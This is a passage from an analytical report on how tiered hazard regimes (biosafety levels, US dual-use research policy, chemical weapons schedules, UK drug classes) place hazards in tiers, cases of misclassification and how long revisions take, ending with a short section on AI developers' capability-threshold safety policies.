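Dual-use policy also aims to prevent deliberate harm, for which there are even fewer data. Gryphon calculated that if someone stole a virus or contaminated material and secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that of accidents. The interval is long because a secret infection is much more likely to spread than one in a laboratory worker, whose health the employer monitors. Casagrande concluded from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety.

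To assess the risk of misuse from published results, the team considered whether the information would help an attacker and whether someone had already published it, but did not estimate a probability.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some researchers doubt that such assessments can reliably settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because data are missing and people differ on how much risk is acceptable. Others reply that the assessments are still worth doing, since many fields assess risks with incomplete data. The second view seems right for comparing two versions of an experiment, where many of the unknowns cancel out, but less convincing as a basis for deciding exactly where a funding ban should begin.

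Records of past reviews might show whether oversight makes experiments safer, but outsiders see little of them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the health department tells other federal bodies the number of higher-risk projects, their risks and the measures taken to mitigate them, but does not share this information more widely.

### What inspection records can show about chemicals

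Clean results from OPCW inspections are some evidence that plants comply with the treaty. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen plants and found no violations, the true share of plants in violation would probably be below 3%, by the same rule of three.

That limit would apply only to violations that inspectors could detect at declared plants, not to secret sites such as those where Syria kept undeclared munitions. A government that wants to cheat also has good reason to avoid its declared plants.

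Inspection results also couldn't easily show whether the schedules are set correctly. If inspectors found more problems at Schedule 2 sites than at Schedule 3 sites, the cause might be the chemicals, or it might be that the OPCW selects sites according to risk only for Schedule 2. If they found no problems in either schedule, the controls might have deterred cheating, or nobody might have wanted to cheat at those plants.

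The records on destroying weapons are much stronger. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is good evidence that verified disarmament can work, but it doesn't help us judge whether 30 tonnes is the right threshold for phosgene.

### How far the tiers match the data

Calibrating a tier to data requires an estimate of how much its controls reduce risk and a decision about how much risk may remain. Biosafety levels come closest to meeting the first requirement because laboratories can measure how well some equipment performs, but the combined effect of a whole level is still unknown. Gryphon's comparisons could help rank dual-use experiments, but they were not the basis for the cutoffs in US policy. The chemical thresholds are exact numbers, but nobody has shown that they correspond to a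 particular level of risk.

None of the three regimes specifies the maximum risk allowed in each tier. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed defining biosafety levels by the maximum risk an experiment may pose rather than by the organism's characteristics. That would require much better accident data, and they suggested following aviation's example.

In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The US government then set up a no-fault system for reporting even minor mistakes. Airline accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their early-1970s level, although other safety improvements probably contributed.

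Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, could pay for significant progress on biosafety research and incident tracking. Another obstacle is that laboratories worry about how others would use incident reports, since a laboratory that carefully records every spill could look more dangerous than one that records none.

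## Which hazards were put in the wrong tier?

Most well-documented laboratory accidents involved hazards that were already in the right tier, so they provide little evidence about which hazards were misplaced. Disputes over particular pathogens, experiments, chemicals and drugs are more informative. Some of these hazards were missing from the tiers or placed too low, and others were under controls that later looked excessive. Each decision should be judged by what regulators knew at the time, because a sensible decision can still turn out badly.

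### Experiments that no rule picked out

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, showed that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though nearly all had caught it from birds.

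The 2004 Fink report had already argued for reviewing such work in advance and had named making a pathogen more transmissible as an experiment of concern. But its recommendations were not binding, and the first DURC policy did not appear until March 2012. Federal rules covered who could hold the virus but did not require anyone to ask beforehand whether the experiment was a good idea, so federal advisers first weighed the danger when the work was finished and the teams wanted to publish it. In December 2011 the advisers asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers, but they reversed that advice the following March after seeing revised versions.

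A review might not have stopped the experiments. Two later projects on highly pathogenic bird flu went through the health department's special review in 2018, and both received approval to continue, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The rules in 2011 clearly lacked a review, but it is less clear that they needed a ban.

Another gap was that US policy did not cover horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer circulates in nature. In July 2017 news broke that researchers at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus in work paid for by a private company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. US policy did not apply to privately funded research in Canada. It would not have applied to a federally funded American team either, because recreating an extinct agent counted as DURC only if the agent was one of the 15 on the list, which included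 smallpox but not horsepox.

Horsepox isn't known to cause serious disease in people, so leaving it off a list of dangerous agents is reasonable in itself. Critics worried that the same method could be used to recreate smallpox, which the world eradicated by 1980. A list that ranks agents by the harm they do doesn't cover this hazard, which came from knowing how to synthesize the virus. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2018 that the scientific and commercial reasons for the project were weak. The researchers who made the virus replied that it might make a safer vaccine and that experts already knew such a synthesis was possible.

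### The Boston University hybrid

In 2022 a team at Boston University wanted to know why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder illness than earlier strains. The team worked at BSL-3 and tested a hybrid that combined omicron's spike protein with the rest of an older strain. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while omicron itself killed none. According to Popular Science, the older strain killed all the mice infected with it, and researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration had earlier made a similar hybrid and got similar results.

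Departmental review under the 2017 framework depended on whether the team could be expected to enhance the virus. The hybrid was more virulent than one parent and less so than the other. The framework had no rule for which parent to compare it with, so a scientist could have answered yes or no in good faith.

The funding was also in dispute. Emily Erbelding, an official at NIH's infectious disease institute, told STAT News that with proper notice the institute could have sent the work for departmental review (McKnight's Senior Living). The team's director said he had no duty to declare it because no agency money had supported that part of the research. He conceded that "it is a murky world" (Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*). The university later told NIH that it had paid for the study itself and that the researchers would correct the funding credits in their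 paper (Boston University, *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*).

The study, published in Nature in January 2023, identified a mutation that may help explain omicron's mildness and could offer a target for treatments, according to *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023). Even after the results were known, the funder and the scientists disagreed about whether the policy covered the work. The case is therefore much better evidence that it was unclear what triggered the policy than it is evidence about whether the experiment was too dangerous, which remains unsettled.

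An earlier dispute raised a similar question. In a US-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers gave one bat coronavirus the spike proteins of eight others and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics think the 2014 funding pause should have applied. Others say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change didn't enhance it. NIH reportedly agreed that it wasn't an enhancement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

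Officials knowingly chose the weaker tier for the COVID-19 virus itself. They told GAO that putting a newly emerged pathogen on the select agent list would burden the clinics and diagnostic laboratories fighting it with extra reports and inspections. The law lets the health department suspend those requirements in an emergency, but for 60 days at most. Officials therefore had to choose between slowing the pandemic response and leaving some risky research on the virus outside the programme. A tier that covered research but exempted patient care would have avoided much of the problem.

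### Four referrals in seven and a half years

Critics also faulted the 2017 framework for being rarely used. By September 2022 the health department had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers modified three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding.

Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. Most of those projects could never have qualified for referral, so the total is a poor baseline for judging whether four referrals were too few. The DURC list includes toxins and livestock viruses that cannot cause a human pandemic, and much of the research on the remaining agents does not try to enhance them.

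The government's own biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2023), found the definitions "too narrow" because they concentrated on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A pathogen that spread very easily but was only moderately virulent might not qualify, even though it could still cause a pandemic. GAO objected that the health department had no standard for deciding when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", so each funding agency had to interpret the phrase itself. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) pointed to mpox experiments that went ahead although some scientists thought they might need departmental review.

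Defenders of the existing rules drew the opposite conclusion from the low number of referrals, arguing that if very few projects try to enhance a pandemic pathogen, the oversight is adequate. The framework could also have worked without producing referrals, because NIH's infectious disease institute lets researchers drop or redesign the part of a proposal that would need departmental review. The health department has not published how many referrals researchers later withdrew.

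The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the trigger missed dangerous work or discouraged it. The criticisms of the wording are more convincing, because anyone can check them against the text and because the Boston University dispute was the kind of disagreement the critics had predicted.

### Nerve agents missing from the schedules

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, helped reveal the programme in the press in 1992, the same year that diplomats finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's schedules did not include the agents. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

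That changed in March 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but a woman who later came across the discarded poison died. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then jointly proposed an extension to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019) notes that these proposals helped to identify the Salisbury agent as a member of one of two families Mirzayanov had described. A public source had described these chemicals years before the attack, so the omission was not a failure of imagination like the one over chlorine.

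Leaving Novichoks off Schedule 1 had a limited effect, because the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to hold them as weapons. Schedule 1 controls might have exposed a careless government, but they probably would not have prevented the Salisbury poisoning, because a state willing to poison someone in secret is also willing to leave a chemical out of its declaration.

The amended schedules took effect in June 2020, adding whole families of chemicals, including the previously missing Novichok nerve agents. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and in October the OPCW announced that its tests had found a nerve agent similar to the scheduled Novichoks but not on the schedules itself. Analysts have since pointed out that this type is still not covered.

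Extending a list can also put hazards in too strict a tier. Russia had proposed adding a fifth group of chemicals to Schedule 1, but the OPCW's technical staff judged that the group did not meet the criteria. Adding it would have applied the strictest controls to chemicals that, on that assessment, did not need them.

### Recombinant DNA and the cost of starting strict

When scientists first joined DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they had almost no data on the risks. The bacterium they used most often has relatives that live in the human gut. Scientists plausibly feared that if it carried genes from a tumour virus and escaped, it might spread a disease that nobody knew how to treat. NIH's 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened strains of bacteria for some of the work, and banned certain experiments.

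NIH then tested the fear directly. Researchers working under maximum containment put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less likely than the virus itself to infect the mice. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become one that causes epidemics. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of the 1970s and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only modest precautions.

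This is the best-supported case of over-classification in biology, because experiments showed that the hazard was smaller than the rules assumed. The strict rules were probably still the right decision in 1976. A few years of delay did much less harm than an epidemic would have, and work done under the rules produced some of the evidence for loosening them.

A hazard can move to a lower level even if its original level was right at the time. The fifth edition of the CDC and NIH handbook recommended BSL-3 for growing West Nile virus, and the sixth edition, in 2020, recommends BSL-2. The virus reached New York in 1999 and then spread across the country through mosquitoes and birds. As with SARS-CoV-2, a laboratory escape mattered less once the virus was widespread, and by 2020 doctors knew that most infected people never feel ill. BSL-3 may have suited a newly arrived virus in 1999 but been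 excessive 20 years later.

*Orientia*, the group of bacteria that causes scrub typhus, is a stronger candidate for a mistake. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* argued in 2019 for moving it down to Risk Group 2. A 2024 review, *Gaps and inconsistencies in the current knowledge and implementation of biosafety*, explains that it was placed higher because experts had based its precautions on *Rickettsia*, a related group that includes the cause of epidemic typhus. The reviewers objected that this was not comparing "like with like", since the two may respond differently to heat and disinfectants. Giving an unfamiliar organism the same tier as a relative is a reasonable start, but that tier can stay in place long after somebody could have checked it.

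### Projects that the 2014 pause stopped

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for a broadly defined set of experiments, and NIH identified 21 projects that contained them. Over the next three years NIH exempted about ten of these projects. Several concerned MERS, a coronavirus that kills about 35% of the people known to have caught it. To test vaccines and drugs, scientists needed animals that could catch MERS, but adapting the virus to mice could count as making it more harmful in a mammal.

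An exemption from the pause required the head of the funding agency to find that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Because this test was about benefits, a dangerous project could pass if it was urgent enough and a harmless one could fail, so the exemptions don't show that the pause was wrong about half the time. The MERS experiments look over-classified mainly because a virus adapted to mice does not usually become more dangerous to people.

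The pause lasted until December 2017 for the projects that stayed on hold. Two of them passed review in 2018, about four years after work on them stopped. Their approval shows that banning them would have been too strict, but it doesn't show that the delay was pointless, since the reviewers also had to decide on safeguards.

### Drug classes and expert scores

Researchers have tested one tiered system, the UK's classes for illegal drugs, by scoring the harm of everything in it. Class A carries the heaviest penalties and Class C the lightest. Nutt, King and Phillips published the best-known comparison, *Drug harms in the UK*, in 2010. Their method had four steps:

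1. A panel of drug specialists met for a day to assess 20 drugs, including alcohol and tobacco.
2. They scored each drug on 16 criteria. Nine concerned harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven concerned harm to others, such as crime and damage to families.
3. On each criterion the most harmful drug received 100 points, and the panel scored the others in proportion.
4. The panel weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into a single score out of 100.

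Alcohol came first with 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Cannabis, in Class B, scored 20, while ecstasy and LSD, both in Class A, scored 9 and 7. The correlation between the scores and the legal classes was almost zero, at 0.04. A 2007 study by Nutt and others, which used a different scoring method and other experts, had also found no significant correlation.

If the scores are right, ecstasy and LSD are classed too high, and alcohol, which has no class, should have one.

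But the scores have serious weaknesses. Rolles and Measham (2011) objected that they mix the harm a drug does with the harm that comes from its being illegal, such as contaminated supplies and the violence of criminal markets. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) doubted that one number could combine such different kinds of harm. They also argued that a ranking would not show which legal controls reduce harm most, which a government needs to know to choose a class. The panel was small, and Nutt had founded the committee behind it after the government dismissed him as its chief drugs adviser. With only 20 drugs and three classes, moving a few drugs could change the correlation noticeably.

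The scores also reflect risk under existing controls rather than the inherent hazard of each drug. Alcohol scores so high partly because it is legal and tens of millions of people in Britain drink it. A Class A drug might score low because it is fairly safe, or because strict laws keep most people away from it. The study is therefore good evidence that British drug classes do not match present harm, but weaker evidence about which drugs are in the wrong class.

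The US government now argues that cannabis is in too strict a tier. It has proposed moving the drug from Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, to Schedule III (Law360's *Cannabis Atty Org Urges DEA To Air Rescheduling Hearings*). DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) has transcripts from 11 days of hearings. In August, the government asked the judge in its closing brief to "expeditiously recommend" the change (Hasse, *Marijuana Rescheduling*, 2026).

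On September 29 the judge halted the case to consider whether to admit a GAO report on how agencies schedule drugs. The report contained no finding on cannabis, and it showed that the Drug Enforcement Administration had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments (NORML, 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). Both sides had filed their final briefs by November 6, and the judge had yet to make a recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

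### The same pathogen in different risk groups

Comparing national lists is another way to look for errors before an accident or complaint exposes them. Tian and Zheng (2014), in *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, list the risk groups that NIH, the European Union and China assigned to pathogens of interest to biosafety and biodefence. China numbers its groups in reverse, with 1 as the most dangerous, so the table below converts them to the scale the others use.

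| Pathogen | NIH | EU | China (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| West Nile virus | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dengue virus | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mpox virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Omsk haemorrhagic fever virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |

NIH and the EU both ranked 43 of the pathogens. They put eight of them (19%) in different groups, and for five more, whether they agreed depended on the strain or species. The EU ranked six of the eight higher than NIH did, and the other two lower. China ranked four other viruses higher than NIH and the EU, which had agreed on them. No two systems put eastern or western equine encephalitis virus in the same group.

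If conditions were the same everywhere, NIH and the EU could not both be right where their placements differ, so their eight disagreements would mean at least eight errors among the 86 placements, or about 9%. The real figure could be higher, because they could agree and both be wrong.

But conditions differ between countries. China's top group includes agents that do not occur in China, which makes sense because an escape there could introduce a new disease. Definitions differ too. In 2014 the EU and China put pathogens that might spread through the community in the second-highest group, while WHO reserved that group for those that do not ordinarily pass from person to person. So some of the disagreements come from different circumstances or wording. The disagreement over the anthrax bacterium is harder to explain that way, since the disease and its treatments are much the same in Europe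 and America.

The same biosafety level can also mean different controls in different countries. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared the published guidance of ten other G20 members with ten key components of US practice and found that the match "varied widely". Guidance from Australia, Canada and China included most of the extra precautions that the US recommends for high-risk agents. GAO did not examine whether laboratories followed the guidance.

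### Do the errors lean one way?

The cases do not clearly show whether hazards are more often put in too high or too low a tier, and counting them would not help much, because people discover the two kinds of error in different ways.

An omission usually comes to light after it has hurt someone or made news. The Novichok cases had victims, while the H5N1, horsepox and Boston University cases, none of which is known to have harmed anybody, came to light through researchers' own publications or press reports about them. An unlisted experiment that a company pays for, finishes safely and never publishes would not appear in the record.

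Controls that are too strict are more likely to draw complaints than controls that are too lax, because the people they restrict notice. A virologist whose grant stops will write to NIH, and a cannabis company will hire a lawyer. These complainants may exaggerate the harm, but complaints also miss some of it, such as the experiments that students never propose because of the rules.

Suppose a regime has wrongly omitted 50 hazards and controlled 50 others too strictly. One in ten of the omissions causes noticeable trouble, and officials eventually accept complaints about half of the excessive controls. The record will then show 5 omissions and 25 cases of excess, so the regime will look far too strict even though its errors are evenly balanced. These numbers are invented, and if newspapers reported every omission and officials ignored most complaints, the same regime would look too lax.

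Over-classification is also easier to prove than under-classification. Scientists can study a hazard under strict controls and find it milder than they feared, as they did with recombinant DNA. A hazard outside the tiers generates no inspections or reports, so it may take an injury to show that it belonged in one. This is one reason the convincing cases of over-classification rest on experiments, while the biological cases of under-classification rest mostly on expert opinion about what might have happened.

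Comparisons that covered a whole list are less vulnerable to this bias because they did not depend on complaints. Nutt and colleagues found that some drugs appeared to be controlled too strictly and others too leniently. NIH and the EU each placed some pathogens in a lower tier than the other did. Neither comparison suggests that tiered regimes are generally too strict or too lax, but drugs and pathogens may be poor guides to dual-use research, for which no similar comparison seems to exist.

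The kind of trigger seems to matter more. Lists usually leave hazards out, as happened with horsepox and the Novichoks, which were missing from lists of specific agents or chemicals. Broad precautions usually cover too much, and the excessive placements in biology came mostly from those that officials adopted when they knew little, such as the 1976 guidelines and the 2014 pause. The 2017 framework is a partial exception. It had no list, but its critics thought it still missed too much because its definition was so strict.

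The random audits in the 2026 policy cover projects that scientists have declared to be outside the policy. They could therefore provide less biased evidence of how often dangerous dual-use research escapes review, but not of how often the policy stops safe work.

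## How are the tiers revised, and how long does it take?

Once there is evidence that a hazard is in the wrong tier, someone has to propose a correction, others have to accept it, and laboratories or companies need time to comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one procedure for this, with deadlines in days. US biology rules change in several ways, from experts rewriting a handbook to the president signing an order.

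### Who can change the chemical schedules

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the treaty's main text very hard to amend. A majority of all members must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and every member that voted for it must then ratify it.

Changes to the schedules follow an easier route:

1. Any member can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it to all the others.
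2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
3. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. Members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
5. If anyone objects, the Conference of all members decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.
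6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

A single country can therefore delay a change to the schedules but cannot veto it. If nobody objects and everyone uses all the time allowed, a change takes about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days).

### The one amendment so far

Members have used this procedure successfully only once, after the Novichok attack in Salisbury on March 4, 2018. The OPCW had confirmed the poison's identity by April 12, but the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did not submit their joint proposal until October 16. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Director-General's evaluation followed on December 14, a day before the deadline. The Council recommended adoption on January 14, 2019, the last day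 allowed.

The Council acted by consensus, but Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision, and its mission called the proposal politically motivated (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*). A member then objected within the 90 days. The OPCW did not name that member in the decision, though Russia is the obvious candidate.

Russia submitted its own proposal in late November 2018, covering five groups of chemicals. According to a Canadian diplomat, Russia refused to remove the fifth group, to which the OPCW's technical staff had objected. The Council rejected the whole proposal on February 25. But if members object to a rejection, that also sends the matter to the Conference.

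The two sides then negotiated, and Russia dropped the fifth group and replaced its first two with the joint proposal's broader versions, according to Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi. Russia kept its third and fourth items, another Novichok agent and a family of nerve agents called carbamates. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019. The Director-General notified members on December 10, and the changes took effect on June 7, 2020, as set out in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

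Without an objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, so the dispute delayed the change by roughly eight months. In return, Schedule 1 gained two entries that the joint proposal lacked, and Russia joined the consensus. That seems a reasonable trade, because the general purpose criterion banned these chemicals as weapons throughout the delay.

A change can also reach national records after it takes effect under the treaty. The Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) gives February 5, 2021, as the date the change took effect for Canada, one of the countries that proposed it.

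### New editions and two-year reviews

CDC and NIH decide when to revise their biosafety handbook. No law sets a timetable, and nobody outside the government can block a new edition, because the handbook is advisory. The six editions came out in 1984, 1988, 1993, 1999, 2007 and 2020, so each gap was longer than the one before. If new evidence about a pathogen is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay before the next edition is half the gap between editions, which was six and a half years between the fifth and sixth.

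The agencies can publish separate guidance between editions, as CDC did for SARS-CoV-2. That works well for a new virus that is getting wide attention, but an old entry that is merely too strict is more likely to wait for the next edition.

Since 2002 Congress has required the health and agriculture departments to review their parts of the select agent list at least every two years. To change the list, the departments publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a binding final rule. The two-year deadline applies only to the review, and finishing a change can take much longer. In March 2020 the departments asked for comments on removing some agents. The resulting changes, which removed three species of *Brucella*, took effect in January 2025.

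The health department can move faster in an emergency. In November 2021 it added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses with immediate effect and took comments afterwards.

### NIH's plan to replace its 1976 guidelines

NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after leading scientists called for a pause in some of the work. The first major relaxation took effect in January 1979. NIH has amended the guidelines many times since, usually by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then making the final decision itself. For example, NIH (2024) took about eight months to go from proposed to final rules on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows.

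On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they may not cover a laboratory that grows a natural strain of a dangerous bacterium. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover laboratory biomedical research with any biohazard that may threaten human health, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund.

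NIH proposes three categories of review:

| Who must approve the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the institution's biosafety committee | New or animal-borne agents for which the CDC and NIH handbook gives no risk group or minimum level; first requests to use lower containment for a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent |
| The full committee | Other work with natural agents in Risk Groups 3 and 4; many genetically modified organisms; prions; toxins on the select agent list |
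| One committee member or a small group | Natural agents in Risk Group 2; modified agents in Risk Group 1; well-studied cell lines; other toxins |

The draft would also make it easier to correct over-classification. A committee now needs NIH's approval to lower the containment for a project, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Under the draft, committees could decide this themselves for Risk Group 2 agents. For Groups 3 and 4, NIH would rule on the first request and publish its approval, and other committees could then allow the same reduction without a new edition of the handbook.

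Corrections in the other direction depend on learning about accidents. NIH would set up a national centre to analyse incidents and near misses, and institutions could report to it confidentially. NIH promises not to use these voluntary reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. The system resembles no-fault reporting in aviation, and it could eventually supply some of the missing data on how well each biosafety level works.

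NIH has not decided whether to keep risk groups as the starting point for assessments, and it asked for comments. Before the draft came out, ABSA International (2026) urged NIH to keep them because biosafety staff around the world understand them. ABSA also asked for realistic deadlines and a way to update the policy promptly as new pathogens and technologies emerge.

Comments closed on October 19, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after NIH finalises it, so a version finalised in December would apply in June 2027 at the earliest, 21 months after NIH announced the overhaul in September 2025. The existing guidelines remain in force until the new policy takes effect.

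### An order with a 120-day deadline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy on dual-use and pandemic research was due to take effect. The text, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) three main writing tasks:

- **A new research policy within 120 days, by September 2, 2025.** The government dated the policy July 20, 2026, ten and a half months late.
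- **New rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA within 90 days, by August 3, 2025.** They came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and will not be in full force until October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*
- **A strategy for research without federal funding within 180 days, by November 1, 2025.** In the July 2026 policy, the US Government still left further action on such research for a working group to explore.

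In the meantime, it was unclear which rules applied. The president had told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which universities had already prepared to follow, but had not said whether they should follow it until then or go back to the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. On May 7 NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, as the order defined it. By May 9 no other federal agency had told its grantees what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

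In June NIH suspended funding for existing projects that met the order's definition and gave grantees until June 30 to find and report any it had missed, according to the University of Maine. Agency heads could make exceptions to the suspension, but they had to report each one to OSTP. Scientists with NIH funding had no settled process for getting a project reviewed.

The select agent regulations and NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines continued to apply throughout. The July 2026 policy replaced all four older dual-use policies, which ended the confusion over them, but the pause at NIH continues, and some projects have now been on hold for about a year and a half.

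### How long the corrections took

Revision lag is the time between evidence that a tier is wrong and the date a correction takes effect. People often disagree about when the evidence was good enough, so the table gives the event from which each lag is measured. Some lags are measured from an official act because the evidence has no clear date.

| Correction | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
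| Novichoks added to Schedule 1 | Press reports reveal the programme, 1992 | In force, June 2020 | About 28 years |
| Novichoks added to Schedule 1 | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | In force, June 2020 | 27 months |
| First DURC policy | Fink report, 2004 | Policy issued, March 2012 | About 8 years |
| First DURC policy | Advisers ask H5N1 teams to withhold details, December 2011 | Policy issued, March 2012 | 3 months |
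| First recombinant DNA guidelines | Scientists call for a pause, July 1974 | Guidelines issued, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines relaxed | Guidelines issued, June 1976 | First major relaxation, January 1979 | 2.5 years |
| Growing West Nile virus moved to BSL-2 | Fifth edition recommends BSL-3, 2007 | Sixth edition, 2020 | 13 years |
| *Brucella* species removed from the select agent list | Departments ask for comments, March 2020 | In force, January 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
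| Departmental review of pandemic pathogen research | Funding pause, October 2014 | Framework adopted, December 2017 | 38 months |
| Policy on dangerous gain-of-function research | Executive order, May 2025 | Policy issued, July 2026; agency guidance still due | More than 14 months |
| New DNA screening rules | Executive order, May 2025 | Full force, October 2027 | 29 months |
| NIH policy for all biohazards | NIH announces the overhaul, September 2025 | Not yet final | At least 21 months |

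The event that starts a revision can affect how long it takes more than the procedure does. The Novichok correction took about 28 years from the first public reports, but the formal procedure took only 600 days of that, from October 2018 to June 2020. Any member could have proposed the change once the treaty took effect in 1997. Shorter deadlines in Article XV would have saved a few months at most, because the main delay was waiting for someone to propose the change.

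The first DURC policy followed a similar pattern. It came eight years after the Fink report, during the argument over the H5N1 studies.

### Schedules, crises and political orders

A scheduled review can correct errors that have not hurt anyone. It is also the most likely way to loosen a control, since a rule that is slightly too strict rarely causes a scandal. The *Brucella* species left the select agent list through a regular review, and West Nile virus moved to a lower biosafety level in a new edition of the handbook. But officials can delay the result. Although the select agent list is due for review every two years, laboratories working with *Brucella* waited nearly five years for a decision.

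Crises speed up decisions, but the corrections tend to be narrow. The 2012 DURC list included the bird flu virus that was in the news but no coronaviruses, although SARS had caused an epidemic nine years earlier. The additions to Schedule 1 covered the poison used in Salisbury but not the one used on Alexei Navalny two months after the additions took effect. Costanzi Research had recommended adding another family of Novichoks and assessing whether the schedules should cover key ingredients for making them.

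Crises also usually lead to tighter controls. COVID-19 was a partial exception, because officials kept the virus itself off the select agent list so that hospitals could respond. A regime that changed only after accidents and attacks would probably accumulate rules that nobody had a reason to remove.

A political order is the quickest way to stop an activity. NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the president signed the order, while public consultation on a new rule would have taken months. An order can also bind every funding agency at once, whereas only the health department adopted a framework under the 2017 guidance.

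But writing a good replacement takes much longer than suspending the old rules, and officials missed the order's deadlines by many months. The order also made universities' preparations for the 2024 policy largely useless. The 2026 rules could be replaced too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a future administration can revise the DNA screening policy, and it can also revise the research policy. This makes mistakes easier to fix than in a treaty, but it gives universities less reason to invest in complying.

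The harm done by a long revision depends largely on which rules apply in the meantime. Chemical companies followed the old schedules until the new ones took effect, and NIH plans a similar handover for its biosafety policy. The 2025 order instead left a gap between the 2024 policy and its replacement. An immediate pause makes sense if the danger is urgent, but officials could have kept the 2024 policy in force for all other research until the replacement was ready.

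The 2026 research policy requires a review at least every four years, which must consider new science and any problems in carrying out the policy. The first is due by July 2030. The United States will have a new president by then, who could replace the policy before that review takes place.

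## How are AI models sorted by dangerous capability today?

AI developers wrote most of the tiers that now apply to AI models, and each developer's tiers cover only its own models. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, nine of which used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed this kind of policy in 2023. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

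The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that build on these policies. The laws mainly rely on a different trigger, the amount of computing used to train a model.
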